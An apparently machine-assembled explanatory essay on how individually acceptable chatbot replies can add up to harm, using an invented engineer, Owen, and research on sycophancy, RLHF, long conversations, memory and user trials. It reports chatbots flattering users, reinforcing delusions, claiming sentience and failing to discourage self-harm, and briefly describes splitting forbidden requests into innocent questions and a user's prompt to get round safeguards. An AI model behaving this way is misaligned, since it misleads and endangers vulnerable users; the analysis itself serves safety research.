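# When acceptable chatbot replies add up to harm, and who is responsible

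## What does it mean for acceptable replies to add up to harm?

Cumulative conversational harm is injury to a chatbot user that comes from a series of replies taken together and that nobody can trace to any single reply. The injury may be a delusion, an emotional dependence, a lost job or, at worst, a suicide. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report to the Virginia legislature from its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites a survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, and counts 16 US states that had passed laws on them by the end of July 2026. The report also cautions that research so far mostly shows that chatbot use and psychological harm occur together, and much less often that one causes the other.

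Take an invented user. Owen is a heating engineer who has built a small motor out of magnets in his garage, and his readings suggest that it gives out more energy than it takes in. No machine can do that; his meter is faulty. He starts discussing the motor with a chatbot in the evenings. Over five weeks its replies, in paraphrase, include these:

- Day 2: That is an interesting result, and keeping a written log of the readings is a good habit.
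- Day 9: Outsiders have sometimes noticed things that specialists missed.
- Day 17: If the readings hold up, the consequences for energy would be enormous.
- Day 26: It hurts when your family doubts something you care about, and you don't need their approval to carry on.
- Day 34: Here is a polite resignation letter, with a list of what a prototype workshop would cost.

On day 36 Owen resigns. A month later he has spent the family's savings, sleeps three hours a night and believes an energy company is watching the house.

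A moderator who saw any one of these replies on its own would approve it. The day 17 reply is even correct, since the consequences would be enormous if the readings held up. But the chatbot doesn't suggest in any of the five replies that he borrow a better meter.

Real transcripts show a similar pattern. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Around half of the logs involved a novel pseudoscientific theory, such as faster-than-light travel, and the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, so the figures describe severe cases and not users at large.

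### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to generate likely continuations of the text it receives. Its output is probabilistic, and JCOTS notes that even the developer cannot predict how the chatbot will answer a given message.

The model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes each request as independent and "stateless". To continue a conversation, the application resends the earlier messages with each new one. If Owen has stayed in one chat, by day 34 the model is generating its reply from his increasingly excited messages and all the chatbot's earlier encouragement. The context window limits the amount of text and is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). For GPT-4o, the model behind 81% of the chats that Moore and colleagues studied,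 OpenAI gives a window of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

Owen would probably open a new chat on some evenings, though, and the replies could then depend on stored memory. ChatGPT first gained a memory in April 2024, when it could save particular details, usually at the user's request. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has drawn on past chats since April 2025, and a 2026 version combines material from many conversations into a continually updated picture of the user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists custom instructions, files and connected email as other possible sources, and says that memory does not retain every detail. So a new chat might start with the stored fact that Owen is developing a high-efficiency motor, without the fact that he wondered one evening whether the meter was wrong. That omission is a guess, but a reply can certainly depend on months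 of history that someone reading the current chat would not see.

### How a policy and a filter judge a reply

Companies set limits on their chatbots partly through a usage policy, a published list of forbidden uses. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage Policies* ruled out, among other things, threats, harassment, terrorism and the promotion of suicide or disordered eating. The rules are addressed to the customer, listing what "you cannot use" the service for, and Owen has used it for none of those things.

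An automated filter works on the text. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation of a filter that the company offers to outside developers, shows the procedure. A separate model takes in a message and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, where a higher score means more confidence that the message belongs in that category. It also returns a yes or no for each category and an overall flag. A still from a war film, for example, scores 0.86 for violence and gets the flag. The developer then decides whether to block the message, pass it to a human reviewer or let it through. The thirteen categories are subdivisions of harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence. None covers encouragement of a false belief, and Owen's five replies would presumably score close to zero on all of them. (ChatGPT itself may run under other filters as well.)

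A per-reply check scores one reply at a time, whether a filter or a human moderator does the scoring. A whole-conversation check evaluates a conversation, or a user's whole history of conversations, as one unit. It needs a rule about conversations as well as a longer input. Someone could run the same thirteen categories over all five weeks of Owen's transcript and still find nothing, because none of them covers what went wrong.

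The same gap appears in a formal definition. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define what they call conversational risk accumulation by three conditions. Let a session *S* consist of turns *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, each a user message and its reply, and let *g* be a risk score that depends on one turn alone. Then:

1. the session as a whole violates some policy, *y*(*S*) = 1;
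2. every turn stays under the per-turn threshold, max *g*(*t*ᵢ) < τ;
3. some other score *G*, which also takes in the earlier turns, does reach a session threshold θ.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Owen's replies score 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, all below the per-turn threshold of 0.5. If *G* is the running total and θ is 0.8, the alarm goes off at the fifth reply, where the total reaches 0.95. The alarm shows when the total became too large, but it doesn't show that the fifth reply caused the harm, since a different order could have put another reply last.

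The policy condition is hard to apply because it requires an existing rule that the session as a whole can violate, and in a case like Owen's, that rule is what is in dispute. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* concedes that a single message may seem harmless while the pattern within or across conversations is more worrying. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced safety updates for risk that emerges over time. However, the announcements are about people in distress and about violence or other real-world harm, and a user like Owen, who is cheerful and has a motor, may show no sign of either until late.

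### Pure, context and mixed cases

Whether a reply counts as acceptable depends on how much of the conversation the judge sees, and this leads to three kinds of cases.

In a pure case, every reply is acceptable even in context, and only the total does harm. Imagine that Owen asks only factual questions, about inventors whom experts wrongly dismissed, odd measurements that turned out to be real, and how to apply for a patent. The chatbot answers accurately each time. After five weeks he has read two hundred true statements, and nearly all of them encourage the same belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) suggests that this could be enough to cause harm. It models a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. In its simulations, such a user can still spiral into a false belief when the chatbot presents only facts, as long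 as it selects the ones that confirm what the user already suspects.

One may object that presenting only one side is itself a fault, and that by the hundredth answer an acceptable reply would have mentioned the other side. If that is right, there are few cases, perhaps none, in which every reply is acceptable but the total is harmful, because in most candidate cases a careful reader of the whole transcript would have changed at least one late reply.

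A conversation is a context case if it contains a reply that looks acceptable alone but not to someone who has read what came before. A request for a resignation letter is ordinary, but it looks different if Owen wrote the night before that he had not slept since Sunday and that his wife had moved out. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) includes tests of this kind, with 100 four-turn conversations in which nobody can judge the current request safely without the earlier turns. In some, a pronoun refers back to risky content; in others, pressure within a relationship builds from turn to turn. Owen's story as first told is a context case if you think the letter of day 34 was a mistake, and close to a pure case if you don't.

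A mixed case is a long run of acceptable replies that also contains some that plainly break the rules. Owen's case would be mixed if, on day 30, the chatbot had told him to stop taking the lithium his psychiatrist prescribed. The benchmark *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which the first violation comes after the opening turn. The logs that Moore and colleagues collected are mixed on a far larger scale. The chatbots in them misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of the messages in which users disclosed suicidal thoughts.

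Much of the research on harmless-looking replies deals with context and mixed cases. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with psychiatric vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. They describe a loop in which replies that seem helpful or benign in isolation become more harmful across turns. A conversation stopped early if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had committed a clinically relevant safety failure. For their experiments on interrupting the loop, the researchers picked out the first reply that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour, so those conversations weren't pure cases of harm from acceptable replies.

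That makes a large difference to who is to blame. In a mixed case, Owen's family can point to the message about lithium, and the company cannot say that every reply met its rules. It is still hard to tell how much of the damage came from that message and how much from the four weeks before it. In a context case, the company may be right that every reply met its rules, but the family can answer that checking each reply together with the earlier messages would have stopped the letter, and ask why the company had no such check. In a pure case, there is no reply to correct, so either nobody is at fault or the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in training that made the model sycophantic (prone to agree with and flatter its user) or in the lack of a check on the whole conversation.

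### Four meanings of "responsible"

When Owen's wife says that the company is responsible, she may mean that it caused his breakdown, and that he would have kept his job without the chatbot. This factual claim is not in itself a criticism, since a storm can cause a breakdown too.

She may mean that the company deserves blame. It does only if it caused the harm, knew or was in a position to know that conversations could go this way, and could have done something about it. A company might cause such a breakdown blamelessly in the first month of a new product, but it would have much less excuse after its hundredth complaint about the same pattern.

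Or she may mean that the company owes the family money. Compensation often follows blame, but a company can owe it without being to blame. Employers pay for their staff's mistakes, and in many legal systems a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it took all reasonable care.

Finally, she may mean that the company must keep this from happening to anyone else. That duty can fall on whoever is best placed to act, including a firm that bought the chatbot after Owen's collapse and had no part in it.

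People easily confuse these claims. The fact that a company could easily prevent a repetition does not show that it was to blame the first time, and changing its model after a tragedy is not an admission that it caused the tragedy. A company also confuses these claims if it argues that it did nothing blameworthy and concludes that it therefore owes nothing.

### What a lawsuit establishes

Most of what the public knows about individual cases comes from civil lawsuits, in which one party (the plaintiff) asks a court to order another (the defendant) to pay money or change its conduct. The plaintiff starts by filing a complaint, which contains the plaintiff's version of the facts and the legal claims based on it. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, typically arguing that the law would provide no remedy even if everything in the complaint were true. A judge who rejects that argument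 lets the case continue without deciding what happened. Many cases then end in a settlement, an agreement that usually involves money and often includes no admission of fault. The allegations in a complaint are therefore not findings, even if the case survives a motion to dismiss or the defendant pays to settle.

Chatbot cases are also hard to judge from a complaint, which quotes perhaps a few dozen messages out of thousands. The plaintiff's lawyers choose the worst ones, which can make the whole conversation look like a mix of acceptable and unacceptable replies. Their selection can also leave out a long acceptable stretch that may have done as much harm. The company's lawyers, in turn, have reason to quote the messages that gave a crisis line's number.

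### Ordinary use

Much of the research on long conversations concerns users who set out to extract forbidden content. Mishra and colleagues give the example of someone who breaks a prohibited procedure into narrow technical questions, each innocent, and assembles the answers. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one copy of a model press another for harmful material. On the first turn, 85 to 100% of the replies were safe, depending on the model and the request. By depth 101, about fifty replies in, the share had fallen to between 15 and 44%.

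The subject here is a different problem, harm to users like Owen in the course of ordinary use. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that an attack has an adversary, a clear criterion for success and an identifiable point of failure, whereas psychological risk can build up gradually without any of these. A single affectionate or flattering reply may be benign, they argue, while repeated or escalating ones may not be, and much depends on circumstances in the user's life that the monitoring system can't access. Blame also falls differently, because a person who splits a weapon recipe into a dozen questions knows what the answers are for.

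The distinction is not always clear. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another. That person was working around a safety measure but also reported harm. Such users still belong with Owen because they were not seeking instructions for hurting anyone, though a company could fairly argue that they bear some responsibility for the harm.

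## How can harmless-looking replies produce harm?

Harmless-looking replies can produce harm by influencing what the user writes next, which the chatbot then builds on. On day 2, Owen writes that his readings look odd, and the chatbot calls them interesting. Encouraged, he writes the next evening that they may be important, and the next reply builds on both his claim and the earlier praise. By the second week, a reply that would have looked like flattery on day 2 matches his tone. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) simulated a user who slides gradually from odd experiences into psychosis, and found the harmful factors in the extended interaction, not in individual responses. The model supported the delusions either by supplying a rationale or by never challenging them.

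### Forty encouraging replies

Suppose Owen starts by giving his motor a 1% chance of working, which is odds of 1 to 99. How far an encouraging reply should move him depends on its likelihood ratio, the probability of getting that reply if the motor works divided by the probability of getting it if the motor doesn't. Let Owen put the ratio at 1.2. He might think, for instance, that a good adviser encourages 60% of the inventors who are right and 50% of those who are wrong. Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs, then tells him to multiply his odds by 1.2 after every reply:

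odds after *n* replies = (1/99) × 1.2ⁿ

| Encouraging replies | Multiplier | Odds that the motor works | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.010 | 1% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.063 | 6% |
| 20 | 38 | 0.39 | 28% |
| 30 | 237 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 40 | 1,470 | 14.8 | 94% |

No single reply looks reckless. The first takes him from 1% to 1.2%, and each one adds less than five percentage points, even in the middle of the climb.

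Owen's multiplication is correct, but he has treated the forty replies as independent evidence when they all came from one model responding to his own enthusiasm. If he counts the agreement as one source, he multiplies once, gets odds of 1.2 to 99 and ends up at 1.2%. If he decides that the chatbot would have encouraged him whether or not the motor worked, the ratio is 1 and he stays at 1%. The unbroken run is strong evidence that this adviser encourages everybody, because one who encourages only 60% of the inventors who are right would produce forty encouragements in a row about once in 750 million tries.

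Batista and Griffiths (2026) describe the general form of this mistake in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. When a chatbot picks examples to fit a user's hypothesis, it produces data as if the hypothesis were true, so a user who treats the examples as independent evidence is using the hypothesis to support itself. They prove that the average belief across many such users is the same after the exchange as before, so the group learns nothing. Yet each user becomes increasingly certain of their initial guess, as the paper's experiment with 557 people also suggests.

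### A user who reasons perfectly

One might hope that a better reasoner than Owen would escape. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Chandra and colleagues, tests that hope in a simulation. A user is unsure about a yes-or-no question and begins at 50%. The conversation has 100 rounds, each with four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, at random but in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure of the false answer, she voices it 70% of the time.
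2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each points to the true answer with probability 3/5 and to the false one with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot mentions one fact. With probability π it says whatever will most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent the fact. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule.

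A conversation counts as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever becomes 99% sure of the false answer. If she takes the chatbot to be impartial, each fact shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 toward the true or the false answer, so she becomes that sure once she has seen twelve more facts favoring the false answer than the true one.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of π, the probability that a reply flatters the user. Hardly any conversations spiraled with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that flattered every time. The rate was already significantly above the baseline at π = 0.1, and they cite an estimate that π is 50 to 70% for actual models. They also ran a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled this trusting user less often than the flatterer did at every level of π, so plain error is only part of the problem.

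Their next version bears directly on pure cases because its chatbot selects facts but never invents them. Spirals became rarer but still increased with π, because a flattering chatbot can choose which true fact to mention. When the user voices the false answer, a chatbot that always flatters looks for a fact that supports it. It has two facts to choose from and fails only if both point the other way, so it succeeds 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would mention a supporting fact 40% of the time. Once the user is about 71% sure of the falsehood, most of the true facts she hears from the flattering chatbot will support it.

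Warning the user about sycophancy helps, but less than one would expect. If she tries to estimate it from the replies, she spirals much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattery is so obvious that she begins to discount it. Selected truths fooled the warned user more often than invented claims did, probably because selection is harder to spot.

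This user gets information only from the chatbot, not from a meter or a sceptical wife. Fifty per cent is also a high initial probability to give a perpetual motion machine, and users who start closer to the truth spiral less often. The model shows that a user can spiral without being foolish, but it can't be used to estimate how many real users do.

### Why chatbots agree so much

Whether a chatbot answers Owen's first message by suggesting a better meter depends largely on its training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual sequence. After the initial training on text, the company trains the model on examples of ideal replies. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them with a set of reward signals, and the process makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals measure correctness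 or safety, and others measure whether people like the reply. Signals of whether people like a reply often come from a reward model, a separate program trained on people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which they would prefer.

Researchers suspected these choices early on. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and a greater likelihood that people would prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can turn a mild preference into a strong tendency. In its idealised version of training, a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward replies.

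Suppose that before this stage the model would endorse Owen's motor in 20% of its replies and correct him in 80%, and that people choose the endorsement over the correction 60% of the time. Under the standard formula for turning choices into rewards, the odds of an endorsement are then multiplied by 1.5 at β = 1 and by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, at β = 5. The share of endorsements rises from 20% to 27% at β = 1 and to 65% at β = 5, even if nobody at the company wants the model to flatter users.

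Actual reward models are less consistent than the example. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. For the others, more pressure toward high scores should produce more correction, and it did when they tested this by selecting the highest-scoring of several replies.

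The human preference for agreement may also be weaker than people often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. The researchers suggest that a model might still learn from such data that agreement is rewarded, and so agree even when the user is wrong.

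They found another possible source in the automated judges that now do some of the rating. When they asked a language model to write grading criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on criteria for twenty such values showed about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than one trained on criteria for the opposite values. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked the values because they expected them to have this effect.

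### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. By OpenAI's account, the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and started to restore an earlier version the next day.

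OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own. Offline tests of the combined model also generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch procedure included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call" and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

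A thumbs-up is an especially bad guide to harm that builds up over a conversation, because it records what someone thinks of one reply just after reading it. Owen could sincerely approve of each of forty replies and still regret them as a whole. The user who rates a reply also wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than independent raters' would, since users who hold a false belief will tend to reward replies that affirm it.

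### What happens as a conversation grows

A chatbot that would correct Owen on the first evening may not do so on the thirtieth. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI conceded that its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

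Part of the reason may be that, as Salmani and Lewis note, developers do most safety training on short, single-prompt examples, which look nothing like a chat of several hundred messages. Earlier messages also affect later replies. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that after one wrong answer, a model can make every later reply consistent with the mistake. In 100-turn tasks, accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns, but replacing the history with a verified summary preserved it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses the term "narrative debt" for a similar effect in conversations with deluded users, where accepting a premise makes the chatbot less likely to intervene later.

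In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how a longer conversation history affects chatbot replies. They took real conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, cut them off before each chatbot reply, and had other models write the reply. When the models were given 350 more messages of the original conversation, the rate at which they failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Every 100 extra messages was also associated with about 4 points more delusional behaviour and 6 points more talk of a personal bond, even after adjusting for the chatbot's earlier behaviour in the chat. They found no detectable effect on sycophancy. However, the histories came mostly from GPT-4o, and a newer model talking to the same person from the start might never have reached that point.

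Length alone doesn't seem to cause the harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a question after 32,000 tokens of unrelated mathematics, science and coding, and inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 points. After personal conversation of the same length, it rose by about 2 points. Models also don't all get worse. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to a simulated user who believes that reality is a computer simulation at the first message, at the fiftieth turn and over the full 116 turns. 404 Media reports that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, in contrast to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that safe responses in its own tests of long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It still described gradual risk as a difficult, long-term challenge.

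A lapse of this kind is usually a context case or a mixed one. For example, someone reading the whole chat could point out that the chatbot stopped giving the hotline number after 300 messages.

### Memory between chats

Stored memory can restart the loop even when the user opens a new chat. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increases ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question, so it may be strongest at the start of a new chat. However, the researchers used tidy profiles of invented users, and real stored memories are patchier.

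*PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for stored memories, distinguishes three kinds of memory that invite sycophancy: a belief, a self-image and a claim to expertise. Owen's profile could hold all three: his belief that his motor yields surplus energy, his image of himself as an inventor whom the experts underrate, and his claim to be a trained engineer. He might then ask a neutral question about how small firms pay for prototypes and get an answer that assumes the motor works.

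Chatbots may be more sycophantic when they rely on memories extracted from old chats than when they reread the chats themselves. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that simply received the earlier conversation, and that the extraction step substantially increased sycophancy. A plausible reason is that extraction keeps what the user asserted and loses what the chatbot said against it. Among other remedies, the paper proposes including the chatbot's side of the exchange. In May 2025, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. The later experiments make a broader increase more likely, at least under test conditions.

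### When the chatbot replaces other people

Personal details also make replies warmer. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that such details increased emotional validation and deference. Someone who feels understood is likely to come back, and the time they spend with the chatbot often replaces time with other people.

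For a user with a false belief, those people are also a source of independent evidence. Suppose that after every fourth chatbot reply, a different acquaintance looks at Owen's motor and doubts it. If each doubt halves his odds, four replies and one doubt multiply them by 1.2⁴ × 0.5, or about 1.04. After forty replies and ten doubts, his confidence in the motor would be 1.4%. Without the acquaintances, the same forty replies would raise it to 94%.

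A chatbot's replies can draw Owen away from other people without telling him to avoid anyone. On day 26, the chatbot tells him that it hurts when your family doubts you. This is a kind thing to say to a man who has just had an argument, but it gives him less reason to go back to the kitchen and finish the argument. In experiments summarised by Batista and Griffiths, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people less willing to repair conflicts. Checking each reply separately would detect very little of this harm, because it lies mostly in the conversations Owen no longer has with other people.

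Companies have mixed incentives about chatbots replacing human contact. According to The Decoder, a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. The same outlet reports that OpenAI later raised its models' compliance with its standards on emotional dependence from 50% to 97%. For a user who had nobody to talk to, a chatbot displaces no one and may be some comfort.

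### Rare failures

A long conversation can also go wrong by chance. Suppose that 1 reply in 1,000 clearly breaks a rule and that failures are independent. The probability of at least one violation in 1,000 replies is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Heavy users receive far more replies than that. The 19 people whose logs Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected received an average of about 9,200 chatbot messages each, which at this rate would include about nine violations per person.

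The argument doesn't require failures to be independent. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *TRACE* that if the chance of a failure, when none has happened yet, never drops below *p*, then the probability of at least one failure in *T* replies is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ. But real failures probably cluster, since Salmani and Lewis's results suggest that one concession makes the next more likely. If failures came in bursts of ten at the same overall rate, only about 10% of users would see any in 1,000 replies, and those users would typically see ten.

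This process produces mixed cases, which better per-reply checks help prevent. Cutting the failure rate to 1 in 100,000 would reduce the 63% to 1%. It would not help Owen, because none of the five replies in his case counted as a violation.

Small effects can also add up across users. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". If an update raised a user's risk of a breakdown from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, there would be 5,000 more breakdowns among 500 million users. Yet a trial with 50,000 people would on average find one case instead of half a case, and nobody would notice the difference. The total doesn't show what happened to each person. Some of the 5,000 may have had five weeks like Owen's, and others a single terrible reply.

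## How strong is the evidence that this happens to users?

To test this directly, researchers would give a flattering chatbot to thousands of people like Owen and a blunt one to thousands more, then count the breakdowns after a few months. No ethics committee would approve that. Researchers have instead run trials that look for milder effects, such as loneliness and attachment, and have studied the records of people who had already come to harm. The trials can show that a chatbot caused an effect, but the effects shown so far are mild. Severe harm does appear in the records, but nobody can tell from them how the same people would have fared without a chatbot.

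### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. Seven of the eleven authors work at MIT and four at OpenAI. They asked participants to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three forms of chatbot (text, a neutral voice and an emotionally expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal and free choice). Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot.

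The differences between the randomised groups were small. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than text users. People assigned personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. The coefficients were between 0.03 and 0.11, on scales spanning three or four points.

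Even these comparisons are slightly flawed, because the chatbot's form affected how long people used it. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4. If longer chats make people lonelier, a comparison at equal time leaves out part of the voice's effect.

The trial also found that people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier after four weeks, socialised less and depended on it more, even after adjustment for their scores at the start. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to chat, with averages ranging from 1 to 28 minutes a day. If a participant's marriage ended in the second week, she might become lonely and therefore talk to ChatGPT for half an hour every night. Her data would look the same as if the chatbot had made her lonely. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start wouldn't correct for this reverse causation, because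 she wasn't lonely then.

Across all participants, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. A trial like this can suggest that one kind of chatbot is worse than another, but not that either is worse than using no chatbot.

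In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's personality much more. In Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with relationship-seeking: humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, and signs of interest in the user. Adding the pattern makes the model warmer and subtracting it makes the model colder, so the researchers could set the level of warmth. A representative sample of 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions, assigned at random, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats.

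At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Over the month, people with a warm version reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and at the end they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers classified 23% of all participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as a signal of dependency. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also discuss personal topics with it.

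Warmth had no detectable effect on the participants' emotional or social health. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect was probably very small. Discussing personal topics left people very slightly worse off than discussing political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations.

The same researchers came closest to testing whether effects accumulate. They had another 1,506 people hold a single conversation and return a month later. Those who had talked to a warm version were then only 1.3 points more inclined to seek AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who had twenty conversations over a month, the difference was 5.8 points, which suggests that the effect builds up with repeated use. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to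 one conversation or to many. The single-conversation group also answered a month after their conversation, while the others had just finished their last, so some of the gap may be due to the effect fading. A group that had its only conversation on the final day would have helped to separate fading from accumulation.

Neither trial was likely to detect a case like Owen's, because he used the chatbot for whole evenings and severe harm is probably too rare to show up in trials of this size. An average effect close to zero can also hide harm to some participants and benefit to others. If 5% got worse by half a standard deviation and another 5% improved by as much, the average would not change.

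### Flattering advice about a quarrel

The month-long trials varied a chatbot's voice, topics and warmth, but not how readily it agreed. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agreement directly. It first compared 11 models with human advisers, and the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

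Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured the effects of such advice. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, those who had talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger for imagined disputes. Whether the reply had a warm or a neutral tone made no detectable difference, and neither did whether people believed that a human had written it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) add in a preprint with the same title that the flattering replies mentioned the other party less often, which may partly explain their effect.

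These experiments are well designed, but they cover only a small part of the problem. They recorded what people said they would do, and many people who refuse to apologise do so a few hours later. The live experiment also had only two groups, so it doesn't show whether flattery hardened people or the other chatbot softened them. This leaves open whether Owen's chatbot made him worse or only failed to make him better. One short exchange also doesn't show whether the effect would build up over forty or level off after the third.

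JCOTS describes another experiment with a representative sample of 3,000 people. Those who talked to sycophantic AI found that later interactions with humans took more effort, and they were less satisfied with their offline social lives. This somewhat supports the idea that a chatbot can displace other people, though the experiment again relies on self-reports.

### Records of ordinary use

Many people use chatbots in ways that could expose them to such effects. According to surveys that JCOTS cites, a quarter of American adults use one almost daily, and 14% have used one for companionship or emotional support. In Kirk and colleagues' British sample, 33% had done so in the previous year and 4% did so every day, mostly with general-purpose chatbots rather than companion apps.

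Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a kind of harm they call disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, where some of them work. In disempowerment, a chatbot leads a user toward false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really the user's own, or actions that conflict with the user's values. The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other Claude models rated them.

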